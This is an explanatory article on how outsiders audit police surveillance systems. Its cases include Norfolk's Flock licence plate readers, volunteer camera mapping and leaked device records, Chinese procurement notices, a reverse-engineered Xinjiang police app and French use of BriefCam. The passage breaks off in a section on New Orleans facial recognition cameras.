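# Can citizens audit AI surveillance systems they cannot see?

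## What does it mean to audit a surveillance system from outside?

Police forces and other public bodies increasingly watch streets and roads with systems that connect cameras to analysis software and searchable databases. Here, "system" means the whole chain, from the camera to what an officer does with the result. In an outside audit, people who do not run the system check what it is and does against a stated rule or claim. Journalists, researchers, campaigners and lawyers have all tried this. They are at a disadvantage because most of the chain is software and records that nobody can see from the street.

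Lee Schmidt, a Navy veteran in Norfolk, Virginia, often drives past small roadside cameras on the way to the supermarket, to church or to his daughter's school. The cameras are licence plate readers, whose software records each passing vehicle's plate and appearance, along with the time and place. Schmidt cannot tell from his car exactly what they record, who can search the recordings, or whether anyone has searched for him. He learned part of the answer by suing the city with another driver, Crystal Arrington. *Opening Brief of Appellants*, by their lawyers Soyfer and Frommer (2026), uses data the city handed over to report that the city's cameras logged Schmidt's car at least 475 times between 19 February and 2 July. Other cameras of the same make in the region brought the total to 526.

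### Six layers

The Norfolk police rent their cameras from Flock Safety, a company that claims to have license plate readers in more than 5,000 American communities. The lawsuit revealed enough about the Norfolk system to examine each layer of it.

| Layer | In Norfolk | What an outsider would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 175 cameras, of a make that on average photographs 97 percent of passing cars | Where the cameras are, and whether they take stills or video |
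| Analytics | Software that reads the plate and notes make, colour and marks such as roof racks and bumper stickers | Which functions are on, with what settings and error rates |
| Database | Tens of millions of sightings a month, which the police keep for 21 days | What the database holds, when deletion happens, and who has copies |
| Searches | Officers need no warrant and no prior approval, but must enter a reason | The search log: who searched, when, for what and why |
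| Sharing | Hundreds of other agencies have access; Norfolk's police can also use 43 cameras that other bodies run in the city | Who has access, and what they have looked up |
| Action taken | Alerts, stops, arrests and evidence in court | Records that tie each stop to the alert or search behind it, including stops that turned up nothing |

Any of these layers can change while the pole looks the same. Flock's readers can now stream and record video. According to Soyfer and Frommer, the company at first denied that its software could detect whether a person was in an image, although it can. Flock Safety's *How Flock Protects and Manages Data* describes the readers as capturing vehicles and not people. That description can be accurate, since detecting a person is far from identifying them, but a member of the public who read it would not guess that the function existed. At the database layer,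 a Virginia law cut the time Norfolk may keep sightings from 30 days to 21, but city officials do not think the limit applies to data that an officer has downloaded.

Facial recognition has the same six layers, with faces in place of plates. In live facial recognition, software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, a set of images of people the police are looking for. London's Metropolitan Police use it mainly to locate wanted people, as *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) describes. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and reports a possible match when the score passes a set level, called the match threshold. With a lower threshold, the software finds more of the people on the watchlist but also flags more people who are not on it. Retrospective facial recognition needs no equipment on the street. After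 the event, an officer takes a stored image, such as a still from a shop's camera, and searches a database of faces for a match.

Plate readers also have confidence thresholds. Flock Safety's *License Plate Reader Policy* (2025) states that the system withholds low-confidence reads from users. It also explains the hot list, the plate reader's version of a watchlist, which contains plates or vehicle descriptions and triggers an alert when a matching car goes by. The threshold and the hot list together determine who gets stopped, but someone standing next to the camera can't learn either.

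### How a system stays hidden

The simplest way to hide surveillance is to use hardware that nobody notices. In *Flock Cameras Are Mapping Your Every Drive*, Jackson (2026), a trial lawyer, describes using DeFlock, a volunteer-made map, to find the nearest Flock camera. It stood at the first main corner of Jackson's housing development, which the family passed several times a day. Jackson still does not know who put it there or why. In *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, an Associated Press investigation, Tau and Burke (2025) found that the US Border Patrol goes further, hiding license plate readers inside the orange and yellow barrels that mark roadworks.

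New software on existing cameras is even harder to notice, because a resident who counted every camera would miss the change. In 2019 Buenos Aires linked its street cameras to a system that matched passers-by against a national database of fugitives. Litigation later showed that the police had improperly run searches on nearly 15,000 people who were not fugitives, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports at least 140 resulting wrongful stops or arrests. Detroit's police added facial recognition to Project Green Light, a camera scheme in the city, from 2017, and *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) recounts that they did so without the city council's approval.

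An agency can also search data that someone collected for another purpose. The Moscow metro introduced Sfera to let passengers pay more quickly by scanning their faces. By 2022 the authorities had used it to identify and detain 141 residents over protests, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026). The Border Patrol uses data from license plate readers run by local police, private companies and the Drug Enforcement Administration. A driver may know about the town's camera but not know that a federal agency reads its data.

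Legal and commercial secrecy also hinders outside audits. Flock and its competitors do not publish where their cameras are, so SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* had to rely on volunteers' counts. Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, told cities and counties in Arizona and Texas to withhold records that the Associated Press had requested under state law. Tau and Burke needed eight former officials and thousands of pages of documents to describe a Border Patrol programme about a decade old, because it combined disguised hardware, borrowed data and withheld records.

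### What an audit can answer

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of a particular target against stated expectations, with the aim of accountability. It calls auditors "external" if they have no contract with the organisation they audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead uses "external" for auditors the organisation hires, and "third-party" for the journalists, non-profits and regulators it does not. In this section, an outside audit is one done by auditors the organisation has not hired. They choose their own targets, but Birhane and colleagues found that they struggle to get the information they need and risk retaliation when they publish.

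What they can hope to establish runs roughly from easy to hard:

1. Does the system exist? A contract, a budget line or a photograph can settle it.
2. Where is it? This takes many sightings, or the agency's permits and site lists.
3. What can it do? Manuals and contracts help, though a function in the manual may be switched off.
4. Who uses it, and why? The answer sits in the search log, which the agency or its supplier holds.
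5. How often is it wrong? False alerts at least leave a trace, in the form of an annoyed innocent person. Missed matches leave none, so measuring them takes a controlled test.
6. Does it obey its rules? An auditor needs a rule precise enough to break, plus evidence from whichever layers the rule covers.

Sania and colleagues give some support for this order. They used public sources to map six AI systems in six countries, including Flock's plate readers, British facial recognition vans and a policing platform in Xinjiang. In both democracies and autocracies, the biggest gaps in public information were about how the systems were designed and tested. They found much about testing for only two systems, the British vans and an Amsterdam welfare-fraud system, and in both cases outside evaluators had worked with local officials. The researchers picked systems that were already fairly well documented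 in public, so the gaps are probably wider elsewhere.

The questions are only roughly in order, and an outsider can sometimes reach the last without answering the fifth. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security set a rule that the Border Patrol's hidden readers would stay in place during an investigation and that agents would then remove them. The Associated Press obtained dozens of camera permits from Arizona and Michigan. In October 2025 its photographer visited the sites listed in more than two dozen of the Arizona applications and found most of the equipment still there. That alone does not prove a breach, since an investigation could still be open at every site. But former officials, police reports and court documents described readers that had become permanent in some places. Outsiders had therefore gathered a written rule, a named target and evidence that bore on the rule, all without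 the agency's help.

Those permits came from public records requests, which are legal demands for documents that a public body holds. Two other sources, AI registers and impact assessments, depend on the agency disclosing information, either voluntarily or because a law requires it. An AI register is a published list of the AI systems that public bodies use. An impact assessment is an agency's written account of a system's expected harms and safeguards, normally prepared before the system is used.

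### Finding, auditing and contesting

Jackson found a camera and the Associated Press audited a programme, but Schmidt and Arrington tried to contest a surveillance system, meaning that they asked somebody with power over it to rule against it. So far they have lost. They had more evidence than almost any other driver in their position: their own sightings, sworn testimony from Flock and the police, and two expert reports. In January 2026 the trial judge held that the cameras caught people too sporadically for their use to count as a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. WHRO (2026) quoted the judge's answer for Norfolk as "not today". The drivers have appealed.

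*Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's article on the limits of transparency, argues more generally that people who call for openness tend to assume that whoever can see a system can understand it, and that whoever understands it can govern it. Both assumptions can fail. Engineers with full access to their own image-recognition software have been unable to explain why it mislabelled people, and exposure changes little when those exposed have nothing to fear from it. Ananny and Crawford would have auditors look more at the people, institutions and data a system connects than at its code. This is a good reason to divide surveillance into six layers, only one of which is analytics.

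They also point out that a disclosure describes a system only at a particular time. Flock's November 2025 policy gave 30 days as the standard retention period for sightings. Nine months later, Fortune (2026) reported that the company was cutting it to seven, so an audit of either claim needs to be dated.

Seeing inside a system still matters. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) surveyed 168 legal cases about automated decisions in fields such as hiring, housing and criminal justice. Challengers who never got access to evidence about the system succeeded in 1 of 11 resolved cases, while those with at least partial access succeeded in 101 of 109. The gap surely overstates the effect of access. Stewart coded every case alone and warns that the cases which reach court are a skewed sample. In borderline cases, Stewart also counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific,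 testable claims, which is somewhat circular because people who can do that have a better case to begin with. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could win against a system while knowing nothing about it. Norfolk fits the second part of Stewart's account, in which a challenger who has obtained the evidence also needs a law that recognises the complaint.

### How much secrecy is reasonable?

Agencies have real reasons for withholding some of this. A suspect who learns that detectives have looked up their plate may well run. Customs and Border Protection argued in Texas that releasing the records would help people evade the police and would endanger officers. Flock Safety (2025) said it removed plates, written reasons and officers' names from the logs that agencies see of one another's searches to protect active investigations and officer safety.

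The people in the database have an interest in secrecy too. Several police departments released search logs without blacking out the license plates, and a website then made the logs searchable. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reports that the site held more than 2.3 million plates by its own count. Even the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes plate readers altogether, says that publishing raw sightings would make matters worse by revealing people's movements to their bosses and political opponents.

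But each of these reasons applies to only part of the system. The risk of evasion is a reason to hide camera locations, but not error rates or the list of agencies with access. It is a weaker reason where cameras are dense. Norfolk's police chief publicly told the city council that it would be difficult to drive any distance without passing one. A suspect with a map might still manage it, since the drivers' expert simulated more than 15,000 trips across the city and about a fifth passed no camera. The need to protect an investigation mostly ends when the investigation does. As for privacy, EFF suggests that agencies will often be able to release an officer's stated purpose for a search and black out the plate.

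One argument against secrecy is that nobody can check a power they do not know about. Senator Edward Markey, whose letter to the Border Patrol's parent agency appears in OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025), called the programme "a dangerous precedent for unchecked government power". In 2022, for example, sheriff's deputies in Texas pulled over Alek Schott, a Houston man, held him by the road for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. The Border Patrol had asked for the stop after noting an overnight trip towards the border. Police call this a "whisper" stop, in which the officer cites a traffic offence and does not mention the tip. A driver who believes the official reason will at most dispute the traffic offence. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol had even proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing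 details of its hidden readers, and when prosecutors drop a case, no judge rules on how it began.

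## How much can people find by mapping cameras themselves?

The camera is usually the only part of a surveillance system that has to be in public view, so anyone can look for it without asking permission. While moving from Washington state to Huntsville, Alabama, Will Freeman kept seeing black poles in the South topped with a camera and a solar panel. Freeman photographed one, and a Google search of the picture led to Flock's website. Over a few days of driving around Huntsville, Freeman found 50 or 60 licence plate readers, some of them made by Motorola. Freeman started the DeFlock map to record them and posted signs about it on the camera poles. When 404 Media's *The Open Source Project DeFlock Is Mapping License Plate Surveillance Cameras* covered the project in late 2024, the map had grown in a week from a few dozen cameras to more than 5,600 worldwide, with more than 1,700 reported in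 the United States.

### From a photograph to a point on the map

DeFlock runs on OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world that anyone can edit. A volunteer who recognises a plate reader marks its location with a point and adds tags, standard labels that software can search. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Tag:surveillance:type=ALPR* lists the tags that identify the point as a plate reader and record its mounting, power supply, maker, operator and direction in degrees clockwise from north. The maker is often obvious from the street because most Flock cameras have a small solar panel, while those of Axis Communications, another supplier, run on mains power. The operator is harder to identify, and mappers often learn it only when a public body answers a records request.

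Other volunteers can then correct the entry. A common mistake is to list Flock Safety as the operator of a camera it only made. An auditor needs to know the actual operator, because a police department has to answer public records requests and a homeowners' association generally does not.

The direction tag can give a clue to a camera's purpose. In downtown Huntsville the cameras formed a ring and all pointed outwards, which suggested that they were mainly there to record cars coming in. A list of addresses would not have shown which way they faced. Freeman also collected the transparency pages that cities and counties have on Flock's website and compared them with the map. Many of those places had no mapped cameras, so volunteers knew where to look next. One was Colton, California, a city of just over 50,000 people for which Flock listed 677 cameras.

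By February 2025, DeFlock held more than 16,000 locations, and EFF's *Anti-Surveillance Mapmaker Refuses Flock Safety's Cease and Desist Demand* (2025) put Flock's share at more than a third. *New Public Map Reveals Scope of America’s License Plate Reader Network* (Brown, 2026) reported over 117,000 cameras in the United States on 22 July 2026. On 20 August, SlashGear counted 133,607, of which 82 percent were Flock's. Flock's share probably rose so much because most of the early entries were outside the United States, and American volunteers then looked for Flock's cameras in particular.

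A map like this can be most misleading where it shows no cameras. In *Where Flock cameras and other license plate readers are watching*, Jennings (2026) used a similar map, Finding Flock, to count cameras by county. The map listed more than 4,000 in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, but fewer than 50 in most counties and none in many. Some of the counties with none listed surely have no cameras, but others may have cameras and no volunteers to map them.

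### Comparing the map with Flock's own records

Flock told reporters in the summer of 2026 that it had more than 120,000 cameras. DeFlock's August figures imply about 110,000 Flock cameras, so its volunteers seemed to have missed about 10,000. Taken alone, that comparison is weak, because the company's figure was round, came without a list of cameras and might have covered different equipment.

A leak made a better comparison possible. In November 2025 Joshua Michael, a cybersecurity researcher, found an access token on a public Flock web page that let anyone query the company's device records without logging in. He says Flock replied only once to several warnings. He took a snapshot of the records in December and published it the following September as *Flock Surveillance Map* (Michael, 2026), which shows about 335,701 devices, each marked as active, planned or decommissioned.

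Mazurov (2026), in *Flock Wants the Most Detailed Map of Its Surveillance Cameras Taken Offline*, concluded from the snapshot that Flock had more than 170,000 cameras and 130,000 other devices, a bigger reach than the company had said. DeFlock The USA, a campaign site critical of Flock, disagreed in *Flock’s Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026). It counted only the plate readers that the records listed as in service and got 123,638.

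| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 115,062 | September 2026 | Flock plate readers on the volunteer map, minus those that volunteers have seen removed |
| More than 120,000 | Summer 2026 | Cameras, according to Flock |
| 123,638 | December 2025 | Plate readers in service, in Flock's records |
| 183,858 | December 2025 | The same models, plus 41,281 planned and 18,939 decommissioned |
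| 214,073 | December 2025 | All devices in service, including microphones and processing units |
| 335,701 | December 2025 | Every device in the records, whatever its type or status |

DeFlock The USA makes the stronger case. Mazurov gives 27,000 acoustic detectors, but the records list only 15,807 of them as in service, so the article's camera total probably also includes hardware that Flock had not yet installed or had already removed. The definition of a camera may also explain some of the difference, as Carscoops' *Researcher Maps 300,000 Flock Devices, Then Flock Tries To Take It Down* (2026) points out.

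The snapshot also suggests that many of the 257,806 devices reported in van Pelt's *The 250,000+ Camera "City-Wide" Network* were other equipment, or cameras that were not running. Van Pelt found the number in a police search log entry from October 2025, when a software bug sent one search to all of those devices, and reasoned that nearly all of them must be cameras because the search was for a plate. But Flock's records from less than two months later list only 214,073 devices of any kind in service.

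The records also help explain DeFlock's growth. In July 2026, its US count of readers from all makers was still below the number of Flock readers in service the previous December. Much of the growth since then must have come from volunteers mapping readers that were already there.

DeFlock The USA says that volunteers have independently accounted for roughly 93 percent of Flock's cameras, based on dividing 115,062 mapped cameras by a fleet total of 123,638. This calculation doesn't require matching individual cameras, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If 10,000 of the mapped cameras were duplicates, misidentified or gone, volunteers would have found only 85 percent of the fleet, but the calculation would still give 93 percent. Removals are a particular concern because a camera stays on the map as active until someone notices it is gone. Volunteers have recorded 10,179 cameras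 of all makes that they later found had been removed.

Another problem is that the two totals are nine months apart, and the records listed 41,281 more plate readers in planning. If Flock had installed half of those by September and removed nothing, the ratio would fall to about 80 percent. Flock's statement that summer suggests slower growth than that, although "more than 120,000" could mean a much higher number.

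Volunteers may not have physically seen every camera on the map, although the site says they did. EFF describes DeFlock as a mixture of crowdsourcing and open-source research, and OpenStreetMap's guidance mentions cameras found through records requests. DeFlock The USA promises never to merge Michael's data into its map. That is the right policy, but it can't stop a volunteer from looking at the leak and then driving to the spot.

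Matching the two datasets camera by camera would settle most of this, because it would show which of Flock's cameras volunteers had missed and which mapped cameras Flock had no record of. The leaked list needs checking as well. Mazurov's outlet, The Intercept, visited six random Arizona locations on it and found a Flock camera at each. That is reassuring, but six is a small sample. If only 61 percent of the listed locations had a camera, all six visits would still find one about one time in twenty. Visiting listed locations also can't reveal cameras missing from the list.

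### Estimating what a map has missed

Most places have no leaked list. A group can still estimate how much it has missed by surveying the area twice, a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team finds 60 cameras, another finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second team found 30 of the first team's 60, or half. If it found half of all the cameras in the area, its 50 imply a total of 100:

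60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together the teams saw 80 different cameras, so the estimate is that both missed 20.

The calculation assumes that the second team was no more likely to find a camera on the first team's list than any other camera. Real surveys tend to violate this assumption because a camera at a main junction is easier to notice than one behind a recycling centre. The overlap is then too large and the estimate too low. If the teams had shared 45 cameras instead of 30, the formula would give about 67. Poor matching can make the estimate too high. If the teams record the same camera at points 40 metres apart and it is counted as two, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. Cameras installed or removed between the surveys also distort the result.

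Two maps that draw on OpenStreetMap are not at all independent. On the day that DeFlock listed 133,607 cameras, SlashGear found 132,225 on another service, FlockHopper, which covers the contiguous United States. The 1 percent difference does not confirm either count if both services display the same OpenStreetMap entries. Every FlockHopper camera would then also be on DeFlock, and the formula would give 133,607 × 132,225 / 132,225 = 133,607. This would imply that DeFlock had missed nothing, however many cameras there actually were.

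A useful second survey would recruit people who had not seen the map and send them down randomly chosen streets. Norfolk would be a good place to try it because the organisers could check their estimate against the known total of 175 police cameras.

### Counting cameras in street photographs

Random sampling also avoids the problem of volunteers choosing where to look. Sheng, Yao and Goel (2021), in *Surveilling Surveillance*, used it to estimate how many surveillance cameras of all kinds were visible from the road in 16 cities. They picked 100,000 random points on each city's roads and retrieved one Google Street View image for each point. Image-recognition software flagged possible cameras, and people checked every one because the software also flagged parking meters and street lamps.

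The researchers then estimated the total number of cameras in each city with the formula K = n / (c × r), where K is the estimated total, n is the number of cameras that people confirmed, c is the share of the city's roadside in the sample, and r is the share of visible cameras that the software catches. In San Francisco, people confirmed 398 cameras in images covering about 39 percent of the roadside. The software had caught 63 percent of the cameras in a test, so the estimate is 398 / (0.39 × 0.63), or roughly 1,600 cameras.

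The estimates ranged from 0.16 cameras per kilometre of road in Los Angeles to 0.95 in Seoul. In the ten American cities, the software and annotators found cameras in 0.38 percent of images from areas where half the residents belonged to a minority, compared with 0.2 percent where a tenth did. The gap remained after accounting for land use. A volunteer map could not easily support this finding, because more mapped cameras in one neighbourhood might only mean more volunteers there.

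The totals are less reliable than the comparisons. Sheng and colleagues measured the 63 percent figure only in San Francisco but applied it everywhere. A camera also takes up only 30 to 50 pixels in a typical image. Because of a coding error, they selected the oldest available pictures instead of the newest, and they withdrew their analysis of change over time. They estimated that New York had 10,100 cameras, while the police there reportedly had access to 18,000.

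Amnesty International counted New York's cameras in the same period, using volunteers instead of software to find them. Thousands of people examined Street View images of road junctions online, and in 2021 Amnesty reported 15,280 cameras in Manhattan, Brooklyn and the Bronx. The citywide count later passed 25,500. That count covered only junctions, so the software-based estimate of 10,100 for the whole city was almost certainly much too low. Both figures are now out of date because most of the images predate the boom in plate readers.

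Sheng and colleagues also provide a rare comparison between an official list of cameras and what is visible from the street. EFF had obtained the locations of 2,660 cameras that San Francisco's prosecutors could use. The researchers collected 13,240 street images taken near those locations and found a camera in only 861 of the images. Some images faced the wrong way or were taken before the camera was installed. But many of the listed cameras appeared to be indoors or otherwise out of sight, and adding more volunteers to a street survey would not have helped find those.

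### When officials will not give locations

Serbia's interior minister said in 2019 that Belgrade would get 1,000 cameras at 800 locations, supplied by the Chinese company Huawei and capable of facial recognition. The ministry refused to tell the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital-rights group, where the cameras were. Campaigners started a project called Thousands of Cameras, in which residents photographed the new devices and marked them on a public map.

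The map showed camera locations that the ministry was still treating as confidential. This weakened the case for secrecy, since anyone planning a crime could have found the same cameras by looking for them. The photographs could not show whether the police had switched on facial recognition, which was what residents most wanted to know.

Some surveillance devices can't be found by looking for them. A fake phone tower, or cell-site simulator, imitates a real one so that nearby phones connect to it and reveal their identities. In 2025 EFF released Rayhunter, free software that runs on a cheap mobile hotspot and checks the messages it receives from towers. It alerts the user to suspicious ones, such as an instruction to switch to the older, less secure 2G network. Real towers sometimes send such messages for innocent reasons, so an alert is only a reason to have an expert examine the recording.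 The absence of an alert doesn't rule out surveillance.

### Flock's letter to DeFlock

Flock has twice used trademark law against people who map its cameras. On 30 January 2025 a lawyer for the company, Matz (2025), wrote to Freeman demanding that DeFlock drop its name and confirm within five days that it had done so. Matz claimed that the name weakened Flock's trademarks and amounted to false advertising, and argued that visitors would assume every camera on the map was Flock's and wrongly blame the company for security flaws mentioned on the site.

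The letter was partly right, since well over half of the mapped cameras at the time may have come from other makers. But Matz did not identify any wrong locations or ask for the map to be taken down, and wrote that Flock did not object to "the free dissemination of truthful information".

EFF (2025) replied for Freeman two weeks later and refused every demand. Federal law on trademark dilution exempts noncommercial use and criticism of the trademark's owner, and EFF argued that DeFlock was both. It also argued that dilution law protects only household names, that Flock's was not one, and that the false-advertising rule covers only commercial advertising. 404 Media's *Flock Threatens Open Source Developer Mapping Its Surveillance Cameras* quotes Freeman's lawyer, Cara Gagliano, on why Flock alleged dilution instead of the more usual infringement. To prove infringement, Flock would have had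 to show that consumers were likely to confuse DeFlock with Flock, and Gagliano thought the company knew how implausible that was.

DeFlock kept its name. But in September 2026, the day after Michael's map appeared, a security company called Doppel, which said it was acting for Flock, asked for the site's removal, according to Carscoops. Doppel complained that the site's use of the Flock Safety trademark could confuse customers, roughly the argument that Gagliano had called implausible. Michael's site says prominently that it is independent of Flock. It was still online a month later. By then Proton, a privacy company, had published its own map from the same data, according to TechRadar's *Proton is hosting a Flock map*, so taking down one site would no longer have hidden much.

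Neither complaint removed a camera from public view, but threats like these can still discourage people from mapping. Freeman had free lawyers and later told EFF of being "totally unprepared" for the letter. Police have also taken an interest in mappers. 404 Media's *The Government Is Monitoring Anti-Flock TikTok and Instagram Accounts* quotes a document about a traffic stop in June 2026, in which University of South Florida police found a device that could locate Flock cameras. The document also described the driver as active in the DeFlock movement.

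### What no map of cameras can show

Even a perfect map would cover only the sensor layer, and not quite all of it. OpenStreetMap records a fixed point, which suits a camera on a pole but not one on a vehicle. SlashGear notes a report that Flock pitched putting devices in 350,000 ride-hailing and delivery cars. The Border Patrol can also move its readers in roadwork barrels. Mappers can't see cameras inside shops, garages and blocks of flats, as the San Francisco list showed.

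Flock's leaked records list thousands of devices that connect to the network but don't look like plate readers, including 21,817 processing units. Mazurov also describes networking equipment that connects cameras from other makers, so a shop's old security camera can join the system. Finding out what software runs behind that camera takes methods other than mapping. Microphones are easier to map, because OpenStreetMap has a tag for gunshot detectors, and volunteers in Fort Worth, Texas, have mapped some. But DeFlock The USA says that councils that argued about cameras often never learned that the same purchase included microphones.

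People who map cameras can't see from the street whether anyone has searched or shared the data. A business with Flock cameras can choose to share its data with the local police, with immigration authorities or with nobody. A driver who finds one of its cameras on DeFlock can take another route, but needs the search log to learn whether an officer has already looked up the car.

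## How can outsiders learn what software runs behind a camera?

Police can change what a camera does without touching it, as in Buenos Aires and Detroit. Flock Safety (2025) launched FreeForm, a search tool that accepts ordinary descriptions, and called it an enhancement to its existing vehicle-recognition software. In an example from SlashGear, an officer can type "red pickup truck with a dog in the bed" and get back pictures of matching vehicles.

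FreeForm can also find people. Flock Safety's product page, *Flock FreeForm*, gives "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" as a sample search. Results for people come from video feeds where the customer has enabled the function, which can include feeds from other makers' cameras. Users can also search cameras that other agencies, businesses or neighbours share with them, and set an alert for the next match. The company stresses that none of this involves facial recognition, but that may make little difference to someone an officer is already tracking by their clothing.

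A contract would show a resident that the local police bought FreeForm, and the product page shows that it can find people, but neither shows whether officers have used it that way. When Flock announced the new search, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote that it had to assume searches might cover bystanders and people inside vehicles. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* later provided evidence of use, from data on searches that police had run. At least hundreds were for people, such as "person on skateboard", and some mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. Some searches covered many hundreds of cameras.

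Outsiders rarely get direct evidence of what software a camera runs. More often they have to work from tenders, manuals, leaks or official statistics, and they can easily mistake proof that software was bought, or that it can do something, for proof that it is being used.

### Reading the tenders

Even governments that publish little about their police often publish what they want to buy, because companies need to know what to bid for. Chinese officials post procurement notices on a national website. Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg of ChinaFile, a digital magazine published by the Asia Society, analysed these notices in *State of Surveillance* (2020) because reporting on the ground in China had become difficult. They kept a notice only if it contained a surveillance term, such as "facial recognition camera", and named a buyer whose job includes monitoring the public, such as a Public Security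 Bureau. They found 76,375 such notices from June 2004 to May 2020. About 7,000 had documents attached, some of them hundreds of pages long.

The attachments sometimes explained what the software was for. In 2019 officials in Xiqiao, a town of about 300,000 people in Guangdong province, planned 300 cameras compatible with facial recognition for the entrances of places such as restaurants, kindergartens and a martial arts gym. Chongxin county in Gansu wanted nearly 400 cameras the same year but listed only five as compatible with facial recognition, three for the bus station and two for a temple. The county may be able to use facial recognition on more than those five, because, as ChinaFile points out, the software works with any camera that has a sharp enough picture.

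A tender is better evidence of what officials want than of what they have. Police in Luchuan county, for example, asked for an algorithm that could spot wigs and fake moustaches, but there may have been no working product to buy. Only 22,061 of the notices announced a winning bidder. The other purchases may have been abandoned, or officials may have failed to post the result or removed it later. The total number of notices also counts some purchases more than once, since a single purchase can produce an initial notice, a correction and an award. Similarly, Reuters reviewed 50 documents about software that compiles files on individuals and found winning bids for only a little more than half, in a report carried by Taipei Times (2022).

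The gaps in the data are systematic. Just 176 notices came from Xinjiang, the western region where the authorities were building an especially extensive system to monitor Uyghurs and other Muslims. ChinaFile thinks officials probably deleted some notices after news reports about them. The New York Times' *China's expanding surveillance state* (2022), whose reporters later received about 100,000 documents from ChinaFile, describes the notices as scattered across pages that are hard to search and often disappear without warning. Anyone who relies on tenders therefore needs to save copies early, and a low count is not a reliable sign of little surveillance.

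### Taking an app apart

In Xinjiang's case, researchers learned more by examining part of the software itself. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data about residents and flags people for investigation. Officials have sent some of those people to "political education" camps. For its 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression*, Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officials use to send information to the platform and receive tasks from it. It hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer the app, which means working out what it does from its code and data.

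The researchers first checked whether the app was real. They rebuilt some of its screens from the code and showed them to a person who knew the app and recognised it. The app's developer had also belonged to the same state-owned military contractor as the platform's supplier. The researchers had identified that supplier from procurement notices.

The code revealed details that a photograph of a camera could not. Officials had to enter a resident's height to the centimetre and the colour of their car. A list of 51 suspicious network tools included WhatsApp and many virtual private networks. The platform sent officers to investigate people who used more electricity than "normal" or left their registered area without permission. The app prompted officers to look into the relatives of people who had obtained a new phone number, and it treated "often avoiding using the front door" as suspicious.

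Human Rights Watch had no username or password and did not connect to the platform's servers. It could therefore read the questions officials had to answer but not their answers, and it could not rebuild every screen. The flags came from the central system, so the app did not show how many people the police had flagged. Human Rights Watch also examined only one version of the app, dated November 2017.

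The best evidence that officials used these forms came from former residents, whom Human Rights Watch had interviewed for an earlier report. The residents described officials asking whether they owned exercise equipment and how they kept in touch with family abroad. The questions had seemed bewildering, and the app helped explain them. Each source was more convincing with the other, since an app can contain forms that nobody fills in, and residents had no way to tell whether an odd question came from a national database or from one official's curiosity.

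### Leaked emails and a user manual

The French police bought software from BriefCam, an Israeli company, to search recorded video faster. An investigator can use it to find every person in a red sweater, for example, instead of watching hours of footage. In November 2023, the investigative news outlet Disclose published *The French National Police is unlawfully using an Israeli facial recognition software*, which used internal Interior Ministry documents to show that the police had used BriefCam since 2015 without declaring it to the CNIL, the French data protection authority. In late 2020, one police official had advised colleagues that "it seems preferable not to talk about it".

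Disclose also got the user manual from the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net. The manual explained how to run facial recognition by selecting a face and clicking a button. Together, the documents and manual were strong evidence that police had bought the software and that it could perform facial recognition. Disclose relied on one anonymous police source for the more serious claim that police were using facial recognition without judicial approval.

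The ministry sent in its own inspectors. Duthe, Girault and colleagues (2024) found in *Usage de logiciels d’analyse vidéo par les services de la police* that the police had not asked for facial recognition. BriefCam had added it in a November 2018 update, switched on by default, without specifically telling users. Only 29 licences included the function, because many units had not updated their software. The units that had updated thus acquired a tool they could not legally use.

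The inspectors counted at least 563 uses of BriefCam, one of which involved facial recognition. After riots in the summer of 2023, investigators loaded photographs of suspects into the software, which found some of the suspects in street footage. Further investigation cleared those suspects, and the police arrested none of them.

The count of one is weak evidence. By default, BriefCam's log kept entries for only 365 days, and it never recorded which functions an officer had used. The inspectors therefore had to ask officers to remember whether they had done something illegal. Duthe and colleagues said they were certain of the officers' good faith, but they could not check it. The gendarmerie, France's other national police force, reported uses only for 2022 and 2023. Investigators had never mentioned BriefCam in court files, so a defence lawyer reading one would not have known to ask about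 it.

CNIL wrote in *Utilisation de BriefCam et d’autres logiciels d’analyse vidéo par l’État* (2024) that it began its own inspection because of the Disclose article, and that its inspectors found no real-time facial recognition but learned of one case where facial recognition was used on recorded video. CNIL ordered the ministry to remove or restrict the facial recognition function. It also visited eight towns, found no use of facial recognition, and ordered six of them to correct other breaches. Some towns were using software to detect gatherings or parking offences automatically, which French law in principle forbids.

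Disclose was right that the police had the software, had hidden it and could recognise faces with it. Its claim of active use remains unproven. But the inspectors also overstated their case when they called facial recognition a "false problem", since nobody has the records that would show how often the police used it.

The same difficulty arose again in 2026, when Disclose reported on the phones that France issues to all its police officers and gendarmes. According to Biometric Update, the phones have had facial matching software since January 2022, and nobody can establish how many searches were illegal. Disclose found six people in Paris, Marseille and Lyon whom police had photographed, some without their consent. Their accounts show that officers use the phones on people in the street, but are little evidence of how often. Leaks have also exposed phone tools elsewhere, including Mobile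 Fortify, a facial recognition app for US immigration agents.

### Matching police reports with Facebook posts

A search of New Orleans's city contracts would not have revealed the facial recognition software its police used, because the police did not buy it. Project NOLA, a non-profit run by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, put more than 200 facial recognition cameras on bars and other buildings. The cameras compared passers-by with a watchlist, and an app sent the names and locations of possible matches to officers' phones. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed that officers had relied on these alerts for two years.

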